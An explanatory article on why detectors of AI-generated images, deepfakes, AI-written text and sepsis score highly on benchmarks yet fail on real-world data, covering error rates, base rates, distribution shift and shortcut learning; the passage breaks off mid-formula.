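# Why detectors with high benchmark accuracy can fail in real use

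## What does a detector's accuracy score measure?

In machine learning, a detector is a model trained on labelled examples to decide whether an input contains a particular thing. Hospitals use detectors to look for disease in scans, security firms to find malware, online platforms to identify deepfakes, and AI companies to catch attacks on their language models. Researchers compare detectors by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed, labelled datasets. Scores above 95% are common, but the same detectors often do far worse on data from another source, and researchers cannot predict this drop from the benchmark score alone.

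The easiest way to see what the score establishes is through one example, a detector that must tell whether an image is a photograph or was made by an AI image generator.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers build most detectors using the same basic procedure, which Hyatt and Lee (2019) describe in *Requirements for Developing Robust Neural Networks*. They collect photographs and generated images, label each one, and split the collection into training, validation and test data. Over many rounds, they adjust the model's weights so that it labels more of the training images correctly. After each round, they measure its accuracy on the validation data, which is not used to adjust the weights. They stop training when that accuracy stops rising. If it is still too low, they change the model's design and start again. Finally, they run the best model on the test data and report the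 result.

The split between training and test data is necessary because a model can do well on its training data without learning anything useful. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the extreme case of a rule that copies the label of the most similar training example. Each training item is most similar to itself, so the rule makes no errors on the training data, however many it makes on new items.

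Splitting a dataset at random into training and test data does not always give a fair test. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images. They made each generated image from a written description of a real one, and gave each description to three or four generators. A random split would have put similar images in both the training and test data, so a detector could have raised its score by recognizing familiar scenes. They therefore kept each real image and all its generated counterparts in the same part of the split.

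Accuracy on held-out items from the same source as the training data is called in-distribution accuracy. This is what most headline scores report.

### The threshold, the error rates and AUC

For each image the detector outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely AI-generated. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an image, and 0.5 is the usual default. (Whether a score of 0.8 really corresponds to an 80% chance is a separate matter, known as calibration.) With a threshold in place, every test image falls into one of four cells. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) gives the counts for a network that met the same generator, Stable Diffusion, in training and in testing:

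| | Flagged as AI-generated | Passed as real |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 AI-generated images | 7,981 | 19 |
| 8,000 photographs | 14 | 7,986 |

The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated images that the detector flags, here 7,981 out of 8,000, or 99.8%. The false positive rate is the share of photographs that it wrongly flags, here 14 out of 8,000, or just under 0.2%. Accuracy is the share of all images in both rows that it classifies correctly, also 99.8%. (In the paper, photographs are the positive class; the table reverses this.) On images from generators that were not in its training data, the detector's accuracy fell significantly, and most of the errors were generated images that it classified as real.

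Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In Seldin's example, a fire alarm protects a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, and calling out the fire brigade for nothing costs 2,000. Calling is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500, far below 0.5. For a platform that automatically deletes whatever its image detector flags, false alarms do more harm than misses, so it would want a high threshold and accept more misses.

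Both error rates depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing one. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

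AUC measures only how well a detector ranks generated images above photographs. Suppose all generated images score between 0.2 and 0.4 and all photographs score below 0.1. The AUC is then a perfect 1.0, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing. Gushchin and colleagues found a similar problem with a real detector, DMID, which reaches an AUC of about 0.92 on images from a version of the FLUX generator but flags only 35% of those images at the default threshold. A lower threshold would catch more, but users need labelled images from the new source to know how much to lower it, and they often don't have them.

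### What a held-out score guarantees

Test accuracy is an estimate. Each test image contributes a 1 if the detector gets it right and a 0 if it does not, and the accuracy is the average. The number that matters to a user is the accuracy over everything the source could supply, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can lie. For *n* independent test items and any margin ε:

P( |measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

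Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n ) ≈ √( 3.69 / 2n )

With 10,000 test items, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if a detector gets 97% of 10,000 test images right, its true accuracy on that source should lie between 95.6% and 98.4%. The 95% confidence means that an interval of this width misses the true accuracy for at most one in twenty test sets drawn from that source.

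The margin of error is larger for smaller test sets: 4.3 points for 1,000 items and 13.6 points for 100. Each error rate also has its own margin, where *n* is the number of items in the relevant class. If only 100 of 10,000 test images are generated, the estimate of overall accuracy is therefore precise, but the true positive rate is uncertain by more than 13 points either way.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's bound is extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, so it overstates the margin of error for very accurate detectors. At 99% accuracy on 10,000 items, the ordinary binomial calculation gives a margin of about 0.2 percentage points.

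This is a strong guarantee, and it holds for any model, however large or opaque, if two conditions are met. The test items must be independent draws from the same distribution as the items the detector will be used on, and nobody may have used them to choose the detector. Testing on ten million images from the same source would shrink the margin to 0.04 points, but the accuracy on any other source would be as unknown as before.

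Hyatt and Lee give face recognition as an example. Developers often trained these systems on datasets with too few women and people of colour. The validation data came from the same datasets, so testing did not reveal the problem during development. On some measures, the finished products performed up to ten times worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men.

### Choosing the best of many models

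Developers usually score dozens of models and keep the best, which makes the winning score too high on average. Seldin compares this to selecting an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. Some poor archers will have a lucky shot, and the more poor archers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is selected.

If 100 image detectors all have a true accuracy of exactly 95% and their errors are independent, the highest score among them on 1,000 validation images will typically be nearly 97%, even though the detector that gets it is no better than the rest.

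Reserving a test set solves this only if the developer doesn't use it to choose a model. Seldin describes a developer who tests one type of model, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps it because it does better on the same test set. The developer has now used the test set to select the network, so the network's score on it is biased too.

The remedy is either fresh data or a wider margin. For *M* candidates, the margin for overstatement becomes √(ln(M/δ)/2n), where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 100 candidates, 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2 points. Because it depends on the logarithm of *M*, even a million candidates would raise it to only 2.9 points. The formula assumes that all the candidates were chosen before anyone saw a score. Developers who keep designing new models in response to earlier scores could in principle overfit faster.

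Choosing detectors by their scores on the same test data seems to inflate those scores only slightly in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out data, while the final ranking was based on separate data that the organisers used only once. The paper found little evidence of substantial overfitting. On a large benchmark, such selection plausibly inflates accuracy by a point or two. A fall of twenty points needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is that later data come from a different distribution than the test data.

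### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians classify these shifts by what changes: the inputs, the share of positives, or the relation between input and label.

**The inputs change.** The images look different, but the right label for any given image stays the same. Images online have usually been compressed, resized, recoloured or screenshotted, and a photograph is still a photograph afterwards. To imitate this, Gushchin and colleagues apply chains of up to five processing steps, drawn from 35 transformations at five strengths. Repeated recompression hurt detection even at its lowest setting. New generators also change the inputs by adding kinds of images that were not in the training data (out-of-distribution data). When the inputs change, the error rates themselves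 change, often because the detector relied on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset only. The new rates cannot be calculated from the old test results.

**The share of positives changes.** Benchmarks often contain about as many generated images as real ones. Real image streams may contain very few. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and run it on 100,000 images:

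| Share AI-generated | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row, and so is its accuracy, 99%. In the last row a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%. The final column is the precision. With π for the share of positives, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it equals

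π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Reporting AUC does not prevent it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that precision depends on the share of positives, while summaries of the ROC curve, such as AUC, do not. If one image in 1,000 were AI-generated, only about 36% of the alarms from the Stable Diffusion network above, which had 14 false alarms in 8,000 photographs, would be correct.

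Shares this low do occur. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) ran a detection scheme over roughly 15 million Twitter profile images and classified 7,723 of them, or 0.052%, as fake. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 150,000 of the same images, nearly twenty times as many.

The base rate can also change which of two detectors is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of several image detectors has a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector, AIDE-ProGAN, but the reported figures imply that the ensemble catches slightly more of the generated images. When 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of the images AIDE-ProGAN flags are AI-generated, compared with 13% of those the ensemble flags.

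A change in the base rate is the easiest of the three kinds of shift to handle. As long as the two error rates stay the same, anyone who roughly knows the base rate can put it into the formula before installing the detector.

**The relation between input and label changes.** The same image should get a different label in use than it did in training. Suppose that a detector's training data counted only fully synthetic pictures as AI-generated and labeled photographs with an AI-edited detail as real. A newsroom that wants to catch AI edits would label those photographs as AI-generated. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this broader definition, and its 600 positive images include edited photographs as well as wholly generated scenes. A detector that learned the narrower definition will miss some of these images because it was trained to label edited photographs as real,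 and more data with the old labels would not help.

### Natural shift and deliberate manipulation

All of these changes can happen without anyone thinking about the detector. A messaging service compresses images to save bandwidth, and a company releases a new generator because it makes better pictures. An adversarial attack, by contrast, deliberately targets the detector. In the usual form, as Hyatt and Lee describe it, the attacker finds the shortest path in the model's internal representation from an input to the boundary with another class, then alters the input along that path. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

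Natural shift and deliberate attacks call for different tests. Natural shift concerns typical conditions, so a good sample of images from the place of use can test for it. An attacker searches for the worst case, and a detector that works well on compressed images may still fail if the attacker searches hard enough. "Robustness" can refer to either, and some scores mix them. For example, the processing steps in REALIS are mostly ordinary ones but include some adversarial attacks.

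Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring natural shift alone. They searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts for fabricated images about public events, and added 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. The people who spread such fabrications may well want to fool viewers, but the search did not select images for having fooled a detector. All ten visual detectors in the study had lower balanced accuracy on this collection than they averaged across eight other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated ones, so a different mix of the two cannot by itself explain the drop. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors the team evaluated answered "real".

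## How much do detectors lose outside their benchmarks?

Measured losses range from a few percentage points to nearly all of a detector's advantage over guessing. Their size depends on the detector and on how the new data differ from the benchmark data. The most recent tests are of synthetic media detectors. Detectors of AI-written text and of disease have had similar losses, though some in each field have done well.

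### Deepfakes from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The material comes from posts that X users flagged and from suspicious media that people uploaded in 2024 to TrueMedia.org, a free deepfake detection service run by a non-profit. The service was open first to journalists and fact-checkers, and later to the general public. Seven people labelled the items by looking for original sources, fact-checks and signs of AI manipulation, and discarded any they could not classify.

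The team chose nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, before seeing any results. It ran them on this material and compared each detector's scores with those on the test data from its original publication. It also trained the detectors further (fine-tuning) on 60% of the new material and tested them on the other 40%.

| Medium | Detector | AUC, original test data | AUC, 2024 material | AUC after fine-tuning |
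|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |

(For NPR after fine-tuning, the paper prints two different values. Its discussion of the results fits the lower one.)

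Chandra and colleagues summarise the second column of scores as average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video figures in the table give a fall of about 41%. These are relative falls, and an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a detector that falls by 50% from a perfect 1.0 does no better than guessing. Measured from 0.5, the average detector lost about 89% of its advantage over guessing on video, 97% on audio and 92% on images.

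At their usual thresholds, the detectors made opposite kinds of errors. P3 flagged every audio clip as fake, including the real ones, and UFD flagged 99% of the real images. NPR flagged only 22% of the real images but missed 71% of the fakes.

Newer generation methods explain part of the loss. GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that looked like the output of diffusion models, the family of generators that includes OpenAI's Sora. After fine-tuning on material that included such videos, the gap shrank to about 5%. The content also differed from that of older datasets, whose videos are usually wholly real or wholly fake. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Even the fine-tuned audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which deepfake makers commonly add. But many errors had no such visible or audible cause. Only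 about a third of the audio errors involved music, and about 5% of the image errors involved overlaid text.

People often turned to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether something was real, so the benchmark contains more hard cases than an ordinary stream of uploads would. The drops in performance are therefore best read as estimates of how much detectors lose on doubtful material.

Fine-tuning restored the audio detectors' scores but did little for the image detectors, perhaps because there were so few images to train on. After fine-tuning, UFD flagged every image. The recovered scores are again in-distribution, since the training and test data were a 60/40 split of the same collection, and they could drop on a new generation of deepfakes.

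Commercial detectors did better. The team tested 22 of them from seven providers, who had not seen the test data. The best video detector reached 78% accuracy, but the second-best reached only 66% and the third 59%. The two best image detectors reached 86% and 82%. The best audio detector reached 89%, but that figure is probably too high, because the labellers sometimes relied on commercial detectors. When they could find no source for a clip, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it.

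No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues give as a lower bound for trained human analysts. They inferred that analysts could reach at least 90% because labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of a sample of items.

### Images that circulated as evidence

Detectors and generators have both improved since then. Yu and colleagues collected fabricated news images that test newer detectors against newer generators. The ten visual detectors scored between 5 and 36 points lower in balanced accuracy on these images than they averaged on eight other benchmarks. The two largest drops were in detectors that the team had made by fine-tuning a large pretrained vision model. The better of these averaged 95% on the other benchmarks and 61% on the news images. Effort had the smallest drop, but it had little room to fall because it averaged only 59% on the other benchmarks.

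Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the AUC of all ten detectors also fell, by 7 to 45 points on a 100-point scale.

The team also tested 14 multimodal models, which take an image and answer in words. Six were specialized for forgery detection, and eight were general-purpose models of the kind people use as chatbots.

| Type of system | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
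|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Specialist multimodal models | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose multimodal models | 52% | 6% | 73% |

These averages hide large differences between systems. FakeVLM, a specialist, caught 67% of the AI images but wrongly flagged half of the photographs. The best system overall, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged fewer than 2%.

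Some of the general-purpose models' lead came from information that visual detectors do not use. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues had both the file as it circulated, often a screenshot of a post, and a crop of the picture itself. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' detection rate by 13 percentage points on average, but raised the visual detectors' rate by 5 points. The largest drops came when cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event. General knowledge also helped. For example, given a cropped picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi-K3 flagged it and cited the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. That advantage may shrink for events too recent to be in a model's training data. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some models' training data may have included these particular fabrications.

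The 24 systems usually missed small edits. The team had the originals of 20 edited photographs, and in 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a fire-safety case in which someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to suggest that a hazard was gone. No system correctly told those two versions apart.

### New generators and local edits

Images from the news differ from older benchmarks in many ways, so it is hard to say why a detector's accuracy falls on them. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests two of the possible causes separately. One test set contains wholly synthetic images from seven recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. The other contains real photographs in which an image model has replaced a region or removed an object.

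Several detectors had scored 91–96% on GenImage, a benchmark whose newest generator dates from 2022. They fell to 52–79% on the wholly synthetic images and to 43–67% on the edited photographs. The scores on edited photographs are plain accuracy on a set with more edited images than real ones, which lowers the scores of detectors that tend to label images as real. The 16 existing detectors in the study had a balanced accuracy of 50–71% on the edited photographs.

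A detector's average score can hide complete failure on one generator. ForgeLens caught 99% of the images from GPT-Image 2, 25% of those from FLUX.2 and none of those from Nano Banana 2. It also correctly classified almost every real photograph, so a company that tested it only on GPT-Image 2 would have seen almost no errors.

Retraining on recent images helped some detectors recognise wholly synthetic images, but did not teach them to handle edits or images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues retrained 13 of the existing detectors on real photographs and images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. One of them, LTD, rose from 56% to 93% on the wholly synthetic images. Some of those images came from a version of Qwen-Image, but the gain extended to the whole set. On edited photographs, the retrained LTD reached only 61% balanced accuracy, and on four collections of images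 from the web it averaged 60%. B-Free, another retrained detector, scored 92% on the synthetic images and 54% on the web collections.

### False alarms on degraded photographs

A detector can also fail by flagging real photographs as generated. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) examines this failure in AEROBLADE, a detection method that needs no training examples. Many image generators create an image in compressed form and then expand it into pixels with a decoder. The compressor and decoder together form an autoencoder. Passing a generated image through the same autoencoder changes it very little, whereas a photograph changes more, so AEROBLADE flags images that change little.

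For each method, Pandey set the threshold to flag 5% of real photographs in ordinary condition, then slightly blurred real photographs. AEROBLADE flagged 48% of the blurred photographs from GenImage, 25% of those from the Synthbuster benchmark and 23% of those from the Chameleon benchmark. Blurring removes fine detail that the autoencoder would otherwise have altered, so a blurred photograph passes through it almost unchanged, as a generated image does. For anyone checking old, out-of-focus or repeatedly shared photographs, the nominal 5% would greatly understate the rate of false alarms.

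A detector can avoid this failure and keep most of its accuracy on new sources. SimLBR, a small classifier that reads the output of a large pretrained vision model, flagged between 4% and 8% of the blurred photographs on the same three benchmarks. Its generated training images all came from one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet it caught 80–85% of the generated images on each benchmark. On a smaller sample of generated images, it caught 90% before any processing and between 87% and 92% after resizing or recompression, while blurring lowered that rate by 8 points. However, it caught only 42% of the images from the generator it handled worst on Synthbuster, and neither WildAIGC-Bench nor DailyBench includes SimLBR.

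Pandey's own detectors, which look for traces of the autoencoder, were more fragile. One caught 87.5% of the generated images on GenImage but only 34% on Chameleon, whose images come from the web. The detectors lost 19 to 27 points after a mild blur or a resize followed by recompression. Their false alarms stayed low because the training data included blurred real photographs. When Pandey left those out, the share of degraded photographs that one version flagged rose from 4% to 40%.

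The traces can depend on tiny details of the generator. The image generator SDXL has two official autoencoders with only slightly different weights. Pandey's training-free score caught 7% of the SDXL images in Synthbuster when it used one autoencoder and all of them when it used the other. A software update that no user would notice could therefore make a detector of this kind miss most of the images it used to catch.

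The design of a test can also change which detector appears to win. The photographs in Synthbuster are much larger than most of the generated images, so Pandey had to make the sizes match. When he shrank the photographs, one of his detectors beat SimLBR by 4 points. When he cropped them instead, it trailed by 10. (Without such matching, image size alone can reveal the answer, a kind of file-format cue that the next section explains.)

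### Is the gap structural?

Some researchers think that these falls follow from the way detection works. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* reports that a team at the Vector Institute in Toronto regards the gap as structural. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give the argument. Detectors learn cues that generators happen to leave behind, and each kind of cue rests on a premise that progress is eroding:

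| Premise | What undermines it |
|---|---|
| A pasted-in face leaves traces where it meets the background | Newer models generate the whole frame, so nothing is pasted |
| Generators leave a characteristic pattern in an image's frequencies | Mixed generation methods produce patterns absent from older training data |
| Fake video flickers, or a face drifts between frames | Newer video models keep frames consistent |
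| Fake faces lack natural blinking, steady gaze or the faint colour changes of a pulse | High-resolution models can imitate these signals |
| Whatever cue remains survives compression and sharing | Social media and video calls re-encode what people send |

Losses in accuracy can add up. A fake on a video call may come from a generator that leaves few of the old flaws, and the call's compression may then remove the rest. Older benchmarks contain material that still has detectable flaws, so high scores on them are little evidence of how well a detector will work on such a call.

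This position paper has no experiments of its own. The tests above support part of its argument, since new generators and recompression removed cues that some detectors relied on. They don't support the stronger conclusion that detection must fail. Fine-tuning brought audio detectors back to an AUC of about 0.9, and SimLBR still worked after resizing and recompression. Ho and colleagues also say in the paper that losing one cue does not make a whole medium useless for detection. "Structural" is most plausible if it means that a detector trained on last year's fakes will keep falling behind unless someone keeps retraining it.

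Their second argument is that even a perfect detector can't prevent a fraud if its warning comes after the victim has sent the money, or if the victim ignores it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25.5 million during a video conference with deepfaked colleagues, and the fraud was discovered weeks later, when the accounts did not match. An attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive failed because the person on the call asked a question that only the real executive could answer. Help Net Security notes that automated detectors played no part in either outcome. Such cases are a skewed sample, however, because calls that a detector blocks seldom make the news.

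Published tests are probably skewed in a similar way. A new benchmark is easier to publish if existing detectors fail on it, and a team proposing its own detector has a reason to show that others fall short. The choice of material also skews results toward larger falls in accuracy, since TrueMedia.org's users sent in doubtful cases, and Jiang and colleagues removed generated images that scored poorly for visual quality. The falls are real for the material tested, but they are not an estimate of the average loss across all detectors and uses.

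### AI-written text

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a proposed settlement with Workado, a company that sold an "AI Content Detector" for identifying AI-written text. Workado had advertised the product as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, which is close to chance.

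The FTC also offered an explanation in its complaint, alleging that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing. Workado had told customers that it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. If the allegation is true, customers who used the detector on marketing copy or blog posts were giving it out-of-distribution data. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. The case ended in a settlement, so no court examined either figure.

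Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between writers. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly, but on average they flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Nearly every TOEFL essay was flagged by at least one detector.

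The likely cause is that many of these detectors relied on how predictable a text is to a language model. AI-written text tends to be predictable, but so does the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

Newer detectors can do much better than those. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts of different genres and lengths. All three commercial products beat the open-source detector. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero, and it remained accurate on short passages and on AI text that "humanizer" tools had rewritten to escape detection. These results show that the failures of 2023 were not an inherent limit of text detection,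 but the study did not repeat the TOEFL comparison, so it does not settle how accurate the newer products are on non-native writers' text.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

One of the best-known older cases comes from medicine. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that uses a patient's records to calculate a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

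*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

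Wong and colleagues tested the model on new patients and also defined sepsis onset differently from Epic. They used clinical criteria for when sepsis began, whereas Epic had built the model around signs that clinicians had already recognised and begun to treat it. A model can do well by Epic's definition simply by following what clinicians do. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

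A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), used Michigan records from before the overhaul to show how much the timing of predictions matters. The original model's AUC was about 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to roughly the level of guessing when the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from the doctors' own decisions, which were part of its input.

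Even so, the model's alerts have helped in at least one setting. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department, where the alerts went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients whose care teams received the alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

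## Why can a detector score well without learning the intended signal?

A detector can score well by using any feature that predicts the label in the benchmark, even one unrelated to what it should detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Researchers also call the feature that the rule relies on a shortcut.

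"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location.

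A test set with the original layout could not have shown which rule the detector learned, because rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all have passed. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended feature, although people assume it is.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a detector of AI-generated images can extract only two features from a file. The intended feature is a trace that image generators leave, which matches the label 90% of the time. The shortcut is the way the file was compressed, which matches the label 98% of the time. Half of the images are AI-generated, and within each class the two features err independently.

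The most accurate rule weights each feature by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the feature is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

intended feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

shortcut: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = ln 49 ≈ 3.89

Each feature adds its weight to the total if it points to "AI-generated" and subtracts it if it points to "photograph". The rule flags the image if the total is above zero. When the two features disagree, the shortcut outweighs the intended feature by 1.69, so the rule always gives the same answer as the shortcut and is right 98% of the time. The intended feature changes only the rule's confidence, which is 99.8% when the features agree and 84% when they don't.

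A developer who compares this rule with one based on the intended feature alone will see 98% against 90% on the validation data, and will keep the 98% rule. More validation data from the same source would only confirm the choice. The difference appears when the shortcut's relation to the label changes:

| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Accuracy of the rule chosen on the benchmark | Accuracy of the intended feature alone |
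|---|---|---|
| 98% (the benchmark) | 98% | 90% |
| 50% (uninformative) | 50% | 90% |
| 10% (mostly reversed) | 10% | 90% |

The second row could describe a platform that recompresses every upload in the same way. The third could arise if generators began saving images in the format that the benchmark's photographs had used, while photographs began arriving as screenshots in the other format. The rule's confidence would also be misleading. With an uninformative shortcut, its confidence would still be 84% whenever the features disagreed, but it would be right in only 10% of those cases.

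This result depends on the shortcut outweighing all the intended evidence combined. Suppose the detector could also extract a second, independent generator trace that agrees with the label 90% of the time. When the two traces agree, their combined weight is 4.39, which exceeds the shortcut's. The best rule would then score 98.6% on the benchmark, 90% when the shortcut is uninformative and 83% when it is mostly reversed. Using all the available evidence would therefore give a detector some protection, but trained networks often leave much of that evidence unused.

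### Simplicity bias

Standard training methods tend to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph into one image, always pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Either half was enough to classify nearly all the images, and GoogLeNet, a standard network, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

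The team trained four standard networks on 50,000 of these images, then scrambled one half of each test image so that it no longer matched the label. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were scrambled, but scrambling the photographs left their answers unchanged and their confidence scores essentially the same.

A second experiment used artificial data in which the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. A single cut-off on the simple feature could classify 95% of the examples correctly. Each of 49 other features could classify all of them correctly, but only with a more complicated rule, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along each feature. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, but those trained with it reached about 95% and ignored the other 49. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy even on data from the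 same source, whereas in the worked example above it maximised the benchmark score.

Part of the explanation may be how networks learn. Training changes the weights in response to errors, so once a network can classify most examples correctly using a simple feature, little error remains for it to learn other features from. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call this gradient starvation.

Shah and colleagues designed their data to bring out the effect, so their results don't show how common it is elsewhere. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same effect at a larger scale, in tasks where texture identifies the class. Networks learned from a few coarse patterns, although many fine-grained patterns had more predictive power. When the coarse patterns were missing from the training data, the networks could learn the fine ones.

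Researchers have also defined "simple" more precisely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a formal definition for small networks. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two features, one that was right 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but had an amplified signal.

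With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less reliable feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks had more. In a version with pictures, the feature's availability depended on how much of the image an object covered. A standard network relied too heavily on the larger object even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. This could help explain why image classifiers often use backgrounds, which usually take up more space than the object.

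Changes to training can weaken the bias, at least in small experiments. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the test with digits and photographs using different activation functions, the formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. One learned function made the network rely more on the digits and another made it rely more on the photographs, so the usual training method does not inevitably produce the bias. But the researchers needed validation data that favoured one half of the image to choose these functions, so they had to know which feature they wanted.

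*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a method that does not need that knowledge. Yunis trained a small network on the digits and photographs, identified the strongest directions in its weights, and retrained it from scratch with those directions blocked. After the first round, swapping the digits between classes made nearly every answer wrong. After many rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 60% of answers wrong, so the network had started to use them. Its accuracy on ordinary validation images fell over those rounds, and the method failed on larger networks.

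More training data helps in some cases and hurts in others. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = complexity of the rule + *N* × average excess error per example

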